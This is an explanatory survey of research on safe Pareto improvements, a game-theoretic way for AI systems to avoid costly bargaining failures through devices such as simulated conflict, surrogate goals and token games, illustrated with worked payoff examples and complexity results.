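# What an AI must understand to recognize and accept safe Pareto improvements

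## Costly bargaining failures and the idea of a safe Pareto improvement

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as under the parties' original strategies, whatever those strategies were. An agent's original strategy is how it would have bargained without the SPI. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Much of the work on SPIs comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with worst-case risks from advanced AI. CLR hopes that SPIs can prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. In the standard examples, both sides make the same demands they would have made without the SPI, and the only change is what happens when those demands are incompatible. An AI can benefit from an SPI only if it, or someone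 directing it, understands what the SPI does and agrees to it.

### How bargaining fails

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including litigation and diplomacy. Two AIs might bargain over how to allocate computing power among the people with a stake in it, or over the written specification of a successor they train together. Each side states a demand, meaning the share or concession it insists on, and says what it will do if the talks fail, such as leave the resource alone or fight. If the demands are compatible, the parties divide the resource accordingly. If they are incompatible and neither party can back down, each does what it said it would do.

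*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) uses "bargaining failure" to mean that agents fail to make compatible demands. War is one example. It hurts everyone, yet each side may accept some risk of it to strengthen its bargaining position.

AI systems may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot, for instance by deploying a subagent whose instructions outsiders can audit. This helps cooperation, because an agent can promise to cooperate on condition that its counterpart has made the same promise, but it also creates a new way for bargaining to fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs, each of which can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because neither AI can verify the other's demand until some time after it is locked in, both may lock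 in 60% before seeing that the other has done the same. The demands then add up to 120% of the resource, and neither successor can give way. This can happen even if neither AI is foolish. If only one had locked in its demand, the other might well have settled for the remaining 40%.

DiGiovanni doubts that it would be enough to make the commitments conditional, so that each AI demands 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. Each AI may reason that if its counterpart knows it will back down from a clash, the counterpart has a strong incentive to cause one by demanding more. Both AIs may therefore keep their unconditional commitments.

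Macé and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way around bargaining failures. First, an AI may have the other abilities that make it powerful without being skilled at avoiding these failures. Second, there may be no single rational way to act in a given dispute, so even arbitrarily capable agents could make incompatible demands if they start from different prior beliefs or take different shortcuts when computation is limited. These are arguments that such failures are possible, and they don't include an estimate of how likely the failures are.

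### What "safe" adds

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if nobody is worse off under it. (Conventional usage also requires that somebody be better off, but the definition of an SPI above does not.) A peaceful compromise is a Pareto improvement on a ruinous war. But negotiating parties have to choose between the compromise and carrying on without one, and nobody knows for certain whether carrying on will lead to war.

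In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so everyone expects mutual defection and can see that a binding agreement to cooperate would be better. It is harder to tell whether an agreement would benefit everyone in Chicken, where each of two drivers wants to drive straight on while the other swerves, and they crash if neither swerves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, ask whether an agreement to choose at random who swerves would benefit both drivers. If each expects the other to swerve without the agreement, both will reject it. It may be quite unclear how the game would have gone without the agreement, and even players with firm forecasts may disagree. They can't resolve this by sharing their forecasts, because claiming to expect the other driver to swerve is itself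 a bargaining move.

A party can know that an SPI is safe without forecasting how the original bargaining would have gone. A change is safe if, for every way that bargaining could have gone, the same strategies leave every party at least as well off once the change is in place. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) formalizes this idea as a transformation of strategies.

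This standard excludes some attractive deals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes a game in which the likely results are 4 for the first player and 0 for the second, or the reverse. Suppose that the two results are equally likely and that nothing else can happen. Each player then expects 2, so a guaranteed 3 apiece looks better to both. It is still not a safe improvement, because whichever player would have received 4 ends up with 3. No SPI on this game gives both players an expected 3. SPIs are for players who have no such probabilities or cannot agree on them, since players who trust the probabilities should prefer the unsafe deal.

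An SPI also protects the parties less than the word "safe" might suggest. A party that would have conceded everything without the SPI may still concede everything with it. The guarantee assumes that the parties' original strategies are the same with and without the change, so it does not cover a counterpart who chooses a more aggressive strategy because they learned of the SPI.

### Keeping the demands, changing the damage

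Oesterheld and Conitzer open their paper with a dispute between two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert where geologists have just found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of strategists whose judgement it trusts but whose choice it cannot predict. Each commission can send its army to claim the desert or hold it back for defence. If both send their armies, a devastating war follows.

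The parliaments can do better without working out what their commissions will decide. Each tells its commission that, if the other parliament gives the same instructions, it must raise no army and must press any claim by sending only the country's leader. The commission must also treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The commissions then face the same dilemma as before, so they should claim the desert in exactly the cases where they would have claimed it by force. Where there would have been a war, two leaders without armies make rival claims to the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer say only that one should "arguably" expect the commissions to treat the two situations alike, and a parliament that doubted this would have no reason to give these instructions.

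Simulated conflict applies the same idea to fighting. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but they agree beforehand that if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of waging a real one. Macé and colleagues describe a version in which two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory hold a lottery for it. Provided that both know each side's odds of winning the war, the lottery gives each side those same odds, so the stronger side keeps its advantage. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as an imperfect historical precedent.

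A surrogate goal is one that an agent adds to its own goals, or to its successor's, in the hope that anyone making threats will target it, because its violation would do no real harm. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann imagines Alice, who fears death threats and makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. An extortionist then threatens to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, ideally just as readily as she would have paid to save her life. But if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the only result is a platinum sphere, and Alice stays alive. How well this works depends largely on how closely the harmless threat matches the real one.

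### Why a fair split is not enough

A more familiar remedy for bargaining failure is to agree on what would be fair. Game theorists have proposed precise rules for deciding this. The Nash solution selects the split that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. Both rules are reasonable, but in many disputes they produce different splits. An AI trained to follow one can therefore deadlock with an AI trained to follow the other, even though each asks only for what is fair under its own rule.

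*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studies this problem. Developers may train AI systems separately, with no contact between the systems before they meet. The paper compares the likely result to the fairness disputes that hold up international climate policy. In its experiments, agents that could adapt to a counterpart's norm cooperated significantly more. Adapting did not prevent every failure, however. An agent that adapts to many norms can cooperate with more counterparts, but it is also easier to exploit. The AI that considers softening its 60% demand faces much the same tradeoff.

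Two parties can accept an SPI without resolving their disagreement. Suppose that one agent insists on half of a resource because it thinks half is fair, while its counterpart insists on 80% and does not care what is fair. Both can agree to simulate a conflict instead of fighting one. Each needs only to prefer a simulated war to a real one, and neither has to endorse the other's demand or even think it sane. DiGiovanni argues that because SPIs of this kind leave the demands unchanged, they also avoid two risks of peacemaking: raising demands, which makes conflict more likely, and lowering them, which makes a party easier to exploit. He adds the condition "all else equal", since parties who expect conflict to be less harmful may set higher demands from the start.

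Parties may still disagree over which SPI to adopt. In the territorial dispute, Macé and colleagues point out, one party might accept only a lottery weighted by its chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only different odds, such as an even chance for each. If both hold out, the original dispute remains unresolved. This is a gap in the claim that SPIs need no agreement, but it is narrower than the original dispute because a party can often be flexible about which SPI it accepts. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that in bargaining cases like the desert, every optimal SPI removes the war, so a party gains even if it lets the other side choose.

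### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann published the first account of them a year later and gave them their name. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea but thought it unworkable, because an agent that really cared about the platinum sphere would want to shield it with another surrogate, or stop caring about it. Baumann answered that the agent could commit to making no further changes, though he admitted it was unclear how.

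Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer then developed the proposal into a general theory of what they called safe Pareto improvements. They presented a first version at a conference on multi-agent systems in May 2021 and published the full journal article in October 2022. They asked what principals can achieve by changing the instructions they give to delegates. Later researchers, including DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé in a 2024 paper, studied when purely self-interested agents would choose to take part.

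In February 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on how AI companies might make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) more likely. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* reports that outside participants pressed for clearer concepts and for tests that catch AI models making unambiguous mistakes. The research agenda that DiGiovanni published for CLR that April includes both. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without any special effort by researchers, but he does not think this is likely enough to rely on. AIs or their developers might first make a crude commitment that rules out an SPI, and it is unclear whether general progress in capabilities will lead AIs to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

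### Recognizing, accepting and proposing

An agent recognizes an SPI if it can correctly tell whether a suggested change would leave every party at least as well off, whatever the original strategies. It accepts an SPI if it agrees to one that a counterpart offers, and it proposes an SPI if it devises and offers one itself. DiGiovanni's agenda includes plans for separate tests of the corresponding failures. A model may misjudge whether a change is an SPI even when given the definition, refuse an SPI because it misunderstands the other side's incentives, or fail to suggest one in a situation that clearly calls for it.

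An agent can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. It can recognize an SPI and still decline it for good reason, for example because it suspects that the counterpart will use the agreement as cover for a higher demand. Under the agenda, a refusal is a failure of reasoning only when it results from confusion. Accepting can also take less ingenuity than proposing. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a very compliant player who goes along with any SPI the others demand, so long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Such a player need not invent anything or hold out for the SPI it likes best, but it must still be able to tell a real SPI from a bad bargain presented as one, or others can exploit its compliance. An agent that proposes must notice that the situation allows an SPI, construct one, and expect the counterpart to see it as an improvement too. How much must an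 agent know about the dispute and its counterpart to do each of these things?

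## What an agent must know before it can call a change safe

To check whether a proposed change is safe, an agent needs a precise definition of safety, and DiGiovanni gives a general one. It starts from a game, which consists of the actions open to each player and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. A strategy profile *p* lists one strategy for each player, and together these strategies determine what everyone does. *P* is the set of profiles that the players might have used. A transformation *f* turns each profile *p* into a changed profile *f*(*p*). The transformation is an SPI on *P* if

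*uᵢ*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(*p*) for every player *i* and every profile *p* in *P*,

where *uᵢ*(*p*) is player *i*'s payoff when everyone follows *p*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* adds that at least one player must gain under at least one profile.

In DiGiovanni's setup, the agents don't yet know which profile they will use, and each is uncertain even about its own strategy. An agent may have handed the bargaining to a delegate whose choices it can't predict, or it may expect to change its strategy after more thought.

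### What the agent does not have to forecast

A small example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* shows how much work an agent avoids because of the words "every profile *p*". Two people each tell an AI assistant to arrange a meeting between them, and three time slots are free. The first person gets a payoff of 3 from meeting in slot 1, and the second gets 3 from meeting in slot 2. Each gets 1 from meeting in any other slot. If the assistants name different slots, the two people don't meet and both get 0.

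The assistants are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. Each person may think that if their own program always picks their favourite slot, the other's program will probably accept it. Both then submit a program that does this, and the meeting never happens.

Suppose both people keep their programs but add a rule that if the programs would have named different slots, both choose slot 3 instead. In three of the nine possible outcomes, the assistants name the same slot and the rule changes nothing. In the other six, both people get 1 instead of 0. However many programs the assistants could run, every pair ends in one of these nine outcomes, so nine comparisons cover them all. Nobody has to estimate how stubborn the other assistant is or how likely the two are to disagree.

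The agent does need to know the payoffs. The paper assumes that both players know them, but real negotiators often don't. If the second person would rather skip the meeting than hold it in slot 3, the same rule leaves that person worse off in six of the nine outcomes. To check this rule, an agent only needs to know that each person prefers slot 3 to no meeting, not by how much. For other changes, it also needs to know how strong the preferences are. One example is a lottery that replaces a conflict but gives one party worse chances than the conflict would.

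The agent must also know which outcomes are feasible. Slot 3 has to be free, and in larger disputes feasibility depends on what the parties can commit to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a game in which no SPI of the kind they study exists unless one player can commit to destroying part of its own payoff. In one outcome of that game, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 0. Raising the first player's payoff there also raises the second's, which changes the second player's incentives. If the second player can commit to destroying its gain, its incentives stay the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the bargaining ends, SPIs exist in essentially every game except those where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

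An agent that overlooks these possibilities will fail to propose good changes and may wrongly conclude that a dispute has no safe improvement, but the oversight won't lead it to approve a bad change.

### What goes into *P* and *f*

Researchers have made the general definition precise in different ways, and what an agent must be sure of depends on which version it uses.

| Work | What *P* contains | What *f* changes | What the agent must be sure of |
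|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and Conitzer | The ways delegates might play any game given to them, while the real game stays fixed | The delegates' game: which actions they may take and how they value the outcomes | The delegates will play the new game as they would have played the old one |
| *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* | Any programs that can respond to each other's code | The programs, which each gain a renegotiation step | The counterpart's program does what its code indicates |
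| Sauerberg and Oesterheld | The same as for Oesterheld and Conitzer | How the players settle the dispute: they make symbolic moves and promise to act on the result | The players will treat the symbolic moves like the real ones and keep their promises |

For Oesterheld and Conitzer, "every *p*" means every way the delegates might play, subject to two assumptions. Delegates never choose an action that is worse for them than some alternative, no matter what the others do, and they play strategically identical games in the same way. If a delegate breaks either assumption, its behaviour lies outside *P* and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The agent therefore has to judge whether its own delegates and the counterpart's satisfy both assumptions.

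The version with programs avoids that judgement because the programs compute the original result and then improve on it. Each program first checks whether its counterpart also renegotiates. If so, it computes what the two original programs would have done against each other. Each side has a rule for which outcome, if any, should replace that result. If the two rules give the same replacement, both programs carry it out. Otherwise, or if the counterpart doesn't renegotiate, the program acts as its original version would have.

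This requires a lot of transparency, because the players must be able to read each other's exact source code and confirm that a program follows the required template. They must also agree to settle the matter through programs. The paper leaves weaker conditions to future work but suggests some looser real-world equivalents. Countries could pass climate bills whose obligations depend on the terms of other countries' bills, and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) could carry out a transaction only if the other party's contract meets certain terms.

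In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) used token games, in which players choose symbols that have no effect until a binding promise gives them one. Their later paper also defines a "simple SPI", which takes much less knowledge to recognize because the agent doesn't have to compare how people would play two different games. Every outcome that could still occur after the change must be at least as good for everyone as every outcome that could have occurred before it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a binding agreement to cooperate is a simple SPI because mutual defection is the only outcome that could occur without it, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. Chicken has no simple SPI because each driver's favourite outcome could occur without an agreement, and no agreement can give both drivers their favourite.

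### A lottery in place of a war

In the scheduling example, the parties know that nobody will meet if the negotiation fails. When failure leads to war, the parties may know that they would fight but not who would win. The lottery that Macé and colleagues describe gives each side the odds of winning it would have in the war. How accurately do the parties have to know those odds?

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. They are risk-neutral, meaning they judge a gamble by its average payoff. A war would lower each one's payoff by 10, and A would win it with probability 0.6. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. They agree to bargain as they otherwise would, but to hold a lottery instead of going to war if bargaining fails. The lottery gives A the prize with probability *q*, so it is worth 100*q* to A and 100(1 − *q*) to B. A gains if *q* is above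 0.5, and B gains if *q* is below 0.7. Both gain only if *q* is between 0.5 and 0.7.

Neither party has to predict whether bargaining will fail. If it succeeds, the lottery never takes place and they divide the prize as they would have anyway. But they do need to estimate A's chance of winning the war. If they set *q* equal to their estimate, they can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction before one of them would have preferred to fight. At an estimate of 0.72, for example, B would have preferred to fight, because it gets 28 from the lottery and would have gotten 30 from the war.

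The tolerable error is the cost of war to each side divided by the value of the prize. If war cost each side 30, any *q* between 0.3 and 0.9 would do. If it cost each side only 1, *q* would have to lie between 0.59 and 0.61. The parties can therefore rely on a cruder forecast when war would be more destructive, which is encouraging because SPIs are meant to prevent catastrophic conflicts. When the costs are unequal, A's cost determines how far *q* can fall below 0.6, and B's determines how far it can rise above 0.6. The side that would suffer less from war therefore tolerates less error in its opponent's favour.

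Now suppose the parties disagree about the odds. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A then values war at 60 and insists on a *q* above 0.6, while B values war at 40 and insists on a *q* below 0.6. No lottery satisfies both, although each has misjudged the odds by only 0.1. As in Chicken, sharing forecasts may not resolve the disagreement, because each side could get better odds in the lottery by exaggerating its prospects.

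A lottery at the true odds of 0.6 raises A's average payoff from 50 to 60 and B's from 30 to 40. But a party can still end up worse off, for example if A loses the lottery in a case where it would have won the war, and gets nothing instead of 90. Whether the lottery is an SPI therefore depends on how the parties describe the game. It is safe, however the bargaining would have gone, if they treat "war" as a single outcome worth 50 to A and 30 to B, but not if they treat "A wins the war" and "B wins the war" as separate outcomes.

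A faithful simulated war avoids this problem because it picks the same winner that the real war would have had. The winner gets 100 instead of 90 and the loser gets 0 instead of −10, so each party gains 10 whoever wins, and the two don't have to agree on A's chances beforehand. They do have to trust the simulation. If it reproduces only the odds and not the actual winner, it is equivalent to a lottery with *q* equal to 0.6.

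Both schemes also depend on the loser honouring the result. Suppose that A would honour a loss in the lottery but B would go to war after one. A wins the lottery with probability 0.6, and B then starts a war that is worth 50 to A. Otherwise A gets nothing. Its average payoff is 30, which is less than the 50 it would get by going to war at once. The lottery at the true odds is worthwhile for A only if it thinks the chance that B will honour a loss is above two-thirds. An agent that understands the payoffs perfectly can still be wrong to call such a proposal safe if it misjudges whether the other party can be held to its promise.

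### The justification gap

Even if A has checked all of this and knows that the lottery is better for it than its original strategy, it may have a third option that is better than both. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs, and DiGiovanni restates it using the general definition. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, every profile in *P* has the delegates playing the real game. An SPI gives them a different game. The proof shows that everyone does at least as well under it as under the real one, but doesn't rule out that some player would do better under another game the players could have given them.

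In the dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia, Aliceland's parliament could skip the agreement about leaders without armies and order its commission to claim the desert by force, whatever Bobbesia does. If Bobbesia learned of the order in time and backed down, Aliceland would get the whole desert. The proof that the agreement is better than letting the commissions decide freely does not cover this order.

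In the war example, suppose that A's original strategy would lead to war, so the lottery raises its payoff from 50 to 60. A could instead offer no lottery, demand 65 of the prize and fight if B refuses. B would then be choosing between 35 and a war worth 30. It might accept, but it might also have locked in an incompatible demand of its own. If B accepts with probability *r*, this third option is worth 65*r* + 50(1 − *r*) to A, which is more than 60 when *r* is above two-thirds. So even if A is certain that the lottery beats its original strategy, it has to forecast B's response to know which option to choose, and SPIs were supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary.

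DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with a transformation that is an SPI on any set of programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* aims to provide one. A can then improve the firm demand for 65, like any other original strategy, by still demanding 65 but offering the lottery if B refuses. This is worth 65*r* + 60(1 − *r*), more than the firm demand alone for any *r* below 1. A still needs a forecast to decide how much to demand, but no longer seems to need one to decide whether to include the lottery.

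That conclusion holds only if *r* stays the same when A adds the lottery, but the lottery gives B a reason to refuse. Accepting A's demand gives B 35, while refusing now leads to a lottery worth 40 to B instead of a war worth 30. Suppose B would have accepted the firm demand with probability *r* = 0.8, which made the demand worth 62 to A. If *r* stays at 0.8, adding the lottery raises this to 64. If B now always refuses, A gets 60, which is less than the 62 it expected without the lottery.

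The paper rules out this change by assuming that the players submit their programs independently, so B can't choose a new program in reply to A's choice. It also assumes each player is certain that, whenever two programs fail to agree on a renegotiated outcome, its counterpart will treat a program that offers to renegotiate the same way it would have treated the original version. An agent can close the gap this way only if it knows that conditions like these hold in its own dispute.

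Oesterheld has discussed another response, splitting the decision into stages. With surrogate goals, the agent should adopt the surrogate goal first and then decide whether to make other commitments. That way, it can judge whether the goal helps while its other choices are still open, without ranking every possible combination of goals and threats. To do this, an AI would need to know which commitments it has already made and which ones its developers or predecessors made on its behalf. If one of those commitments already fixes its demands, it is too late to adopt the surrogate goal first.

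The gap also makes it harder to test whether a model understands SPIs, since a model may refuse one because it sees a better third option. To count the refusal as a mistake, test designers must specify which alternatives the model has and what it can reasonably believe about the counterpart. The phrase "what you would have done without the SPI" is easy to misread because it could mean either the ordinary way of playing the game or the best strategy available without the SPI. DiGiovanni wants a benchmark for AI research assistants to test whether they can find places where a document conflates different meanings of that phrase.

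## Judging that two games are equivalent

Many SPIs replace one game with another, as the parliaments of Aliceland and Bobbesia did. Such a replacement is safe only if the players would play the new game as they would have played the old one. Game theorists have a precise test for when to expect this, and an agent that knows the payoffs of both games can apply it in four steps.

### The test in four steps

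Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the test with a game they call Chicken with Concede. Player 1 can Dare or Swerve, and Player 2 can Dare, Swerve or Concede. Each cell below gives Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's.

| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves | Player 2 Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The agent first writes down this table, then deletes every strictly dominated action, meaning one that gives a player less than some other action would, whatever the other players do. Conceding always gives Player 2 a payoff of 0, while Swerving gives 1 or 3, so the agent deletes Concede. Deleting one action can make another dominated, so the agent repeats this step until no dominated actions remain. The order of the deletions doesn't affect the result. Here one deletion is enough, and ordinary Chicken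 remains.

In the third step, the agent pairs each remaining action with an action in the new game. For each player, a single formula must turn every old payoff into the new one:

new payoff = *m* × old payoff + *b*, with *m* greater than 0.

The numbers *m* and *b* can differ between players, but each player's must be the same in every outcome. Two games that allow such a pairing are isomorphic. The formula works like a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not which day is warmer. The formula also preserves each player's ranking of gambles, so a player has the same reasons for choosing each action in both games.

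The fourth step is to check that every outcome of the new game is at least as good for each player as the corresponding outcome of the original game. Isomorphism alone doesn't ensure this, because a game in which every player gets 100 less in every outcome is also isomorphic to the original.

The new game in this example is a token game. Each player writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The players have promised beforehand what they will do for each combination.

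| Who writes "Dare" | Payoffs in Chicken | What the players have promised to do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −9, −9 | Both Dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both Swerve | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 | 5, 1 | Player 1 Dares, Player 2 Concedes, and Player 1 pays Player 2 3 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 | 1, 5 | Player 2 Concedes, and Player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither | 3, 3 | Player 2 Concedes, and Player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

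In the second row, for example, Daring against Concede gives 8 and 0, and the payment of 3 turns this into 5 and 3. In the first row, the mixture gives each player (5/12) × (−9) + (7/12) × 3 = −2. Every new payoff equals 0.5*v* + 2.5, where *v* is the corresponding payoff in ordinary Chicken. This is more than *v* when *v* is below 5 and equal to *v* at 5. No payoff in ordinary Chicken is above 5, so neither player is worse off.

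The players' promise has to include a crash that is bad enough to discourage Daring. If they promised instead that each would get 4 when both write "Dare", writing "Dare" would be better than writing "Swerve" whatever the other player wrote. Both would write it and get 4, including a player who would have won 5 in the original game. In the original game, Daring is worthwhile only if the chance that the other player Dares is below one in six, and the token game has the same threshold. The parliaments in the desert dispute could remove all the harm of war because they told their commissions to treat a harmless clash as a disaster. Players who decide for themselves and care about their real payoffs would not be deterred by a harmless clash, so their crash has to involve a real loss.

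The token game also relies on the action the agent deleted. Player 2 would never choose Concede, but conceding raises the players' combined payoff to 8, and no other outcome totals more than 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that without Concede, payments cannot produce an SPI on this game. An agent should therefore ignore dominated actions when it predicts play but remember them when it looks for improvements.

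### What one wrong payoff does

Two different payoffs are enough to determine a player's *m* and *b*, and all of that player's other payoffs must then fit the same formula. Suppose Swerving while the other player Dares is worth 2 to Player 1, although the table lists 1. The token game is still at least as good in every paired outcome, so the proposal passes the fourth step. But it fails the third, because no single choice of *m* and *b* turns −9, 2, 3 and 5 into −2, 3, 4 and 5.

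This can hurt both players. Player 1's true threshold for Daring in the original game is now about 15.4%, while in the token game it is still 16.7%. If Player 1 puts the chance that Player 2 will Dare at 16%, it would Swerve in the original game but write "Dare" in the token game. If Player 2 does Dare, the original game gives them 2 and 5, and the token game gives them −2 each. The harm occurs only if Player 1's estimate falls in the narrow range between the two thresholds, so a small error removes the guarantee without making the token game a bad choice overall.

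An error about dominance can do more damage. If conceding to a Daring opponent were worth 1.1 to Player 2, Swerving would no longer always be better than conceding. Player 2 would then have three actions to consider, which the agent couldn't pair one-to-one with two tokens. Player 1 might also have received 8 without the agreement, but the token game gives it at most 5.

Such slips are easy to make. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's May 2025 paper describes two countries that dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. After the deletions, each country can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Each gets −10 if both send navies and 2 if both make announcements. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The paper's formula for the token game, 0.6*v* + 2, turns −10 into −4, but the printed token game has −5.5. A country that expects a 21% chance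 of meeting the other navy would send its own in the original game but make an announcement in the printed token game. If the other country also makes an announcement, the first gets 3.2 instead of the 5 it would have got by sending its navy. Replacing the −5.5 outcome with an even chance of two navies or two announcements would fix the error, since that gives exactly −4.

Some games can be usefully compared even if they don't match exactly. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider a game in which two players each choose between a bold action and a cautious one. If both are bold, each gets 8, and if both are cautious, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the bold player gets 0 and the cautious one gets 4. If the payoffs change so that the bold action becomes more attractive to both players, it seems reasonable to expect that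 anyone who would have been bold before will still be bold, while a cautious player might choose either action.

This forecast depends only on the direction of the changes, but is weaker. In their example, two players who would both have been cautious could now choose differently and end up with 1 and 3 instead of 7 each. The new game is a safe improvement if the agent also assumes that the players always reach an equilibrium, an outcome in which neither would gain by changing only their own action. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that assumption questionable when a game has several equilibria.

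### Do real agents play this way?

The four-step test relies on two assumptions from Oesterheld and Conitzer. The first is that delegates act as if strictly dominated actions didn't exist. The second is that, once those actions are removed, delegates play isomorphic games in the same way. Under these assumptions, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that every SPI either passes the four-step test or is a simple SPI, like the agreement to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

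Oesterheld and Conitzer note in their 2022 paper that game theorists have rarely questioned the deletion of dominated actions. But deleting them becomes implausible if the players can make further commitments or will play repeatedly. In one of their examples, Player 1 can steal from a shared resource or refrain, and Player 2 can guard it or leave it open. Whatever Player 2 does, Player 1 gets one more by stealing than by refraining. If Player 1 steals and Player 2 guards, Player 1 gets 1. But if Player 1 can bind itself to refrain, the dominated action, it should do so, because Player 2 then does best by leaving the resource open and Player 1 gets 4. AI systems may be unusually good at binding themselves, so an agent that judges equivalence by deleting dominated actions has to know that its counterpart cannot make further commitments.

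Repeated deletion also requires players to trust each other's reasoning. One of the games in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper has an action called Superdove, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 5 if Player 2 refrains from exploiting it and −2 otherwise. Refraining is dominated for Player 2, and the agent can delete Superdove only after deleting refraining. To rule out Superdove, Player 1 must therefore be confident that Player 2 won't refrain, and an agent predicting Player 1's choice must know that Player 1 is confident of this.

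To show that the two assumptions don't contradict each other, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each player owns a book of games. The book has one page for each family of isomorphic games, and each page lists a recommended action. A player deletes the dominated actions, finds the page for the game that remains, and translates the recommendation back into the game at hand. Players who follow such books satisfy both assumptions, so such players are possible, but real players may choose differently.

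People often respond to things that a payoff table leaves out. Schelling observed that when two people can win a prize by naming the same side of a coin, most say heads, although matching on tails would win the same prize. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if context affects the choice, it belongs in the description of the game and must carry over to a new game along with the actions. This keeps the assumption intact but makes it harder to apply, because the agent has to know which details of a description affect its counterpart.

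A language model receives a dispute as a description, and the description of a token game is quite different from that of a car race or a war. Its training may have taught it to be careful around crashes but not equally careful around the word "Dare" on a piece of paper. Suppose two models play Chicken with Concede, and each Dares independently 10% of the time when the prompt describes cars. Each gets 2.88 on average. If they write "Dare" 40% of the time in the token game, each still does better, with 3.04. If they write it half the time, each gets only 2.5. The token game can therefore remain an improvement even if the models' choices depend somewhat on wording, but the payoffs no longer guarantee that it is safe.

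Developers can measure this sensitivity in their own model by giving it many pairs of isomorphic games with different stories and comparing its choices. Testing only whether the model can explain that the games are isomorphic is not enough, since it might explain this correctly and still play them differently.

Token games remove one worry about learned agents. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme, the parties must be confident that a delegate acts on the altered goals it was given, which may require examining closely how it makes decisions. In a token game, the parties can keep their own goals, and an observer can check afterwards whether they did what they promised, so courts or the threat of a bad reputation can enforce the promises. But the parties still have to expect similar play in both games.

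### How hard it is to find an SPI

An agent that wants to propose an SPI may have to search through many candidates. Computer scientists call a problem polynomial if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, and they usually treat such problems as manageable. If a problem is NP-complete, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. How hard it is to find an SPI depends on what the players can change.

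| What the players can change | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Their delegates' goals and available actions | Does an SPI exist? | NP-complete, even with two players |
| Which actions they promise not to use | Does an SPI exist? | NP-complete, even if only one player gives up actions |
| Which actions they promise not to use | Is this particular promise an SPI? | As hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure |
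| How they settle the dispute, using token games with lotteries | Does an SPI exist? | Polynomial |

For the first row, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that deleting dominated actions is quick. The slow part is fitting the remaining actions into the original game so that every outcome is at least as good as the one it is paired with. If the players have *m* actions in total and *l* remain after the deletions, the search takes on the order of *mˡ* steps. With 20 actions, that is 160,000 steps if 4 remain and about 10 trillion if 10 remain. So the result doesn't rule out quick answers in disputes where only a few serious options remain.

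Recognizing an SPI can be much easier than finding one if the proposer says which actions correspond. Suppose two players each have ten actions left. There are about 13 trillion ways to pair the actions of the old game with those of a new one, although good algorithms don't try them all. If the proposal includes the pairing, the agent only has to check both players' payoffs in 100 outcomes. If several pairings work, it doesn't matter which one the proposer chooses. Every valid pairing matches each player's best payoff in the old game with their best in the new one, and their worst with their worst. This fixes *m* and *b*, so all valid pairings change the payoffs in the same way.

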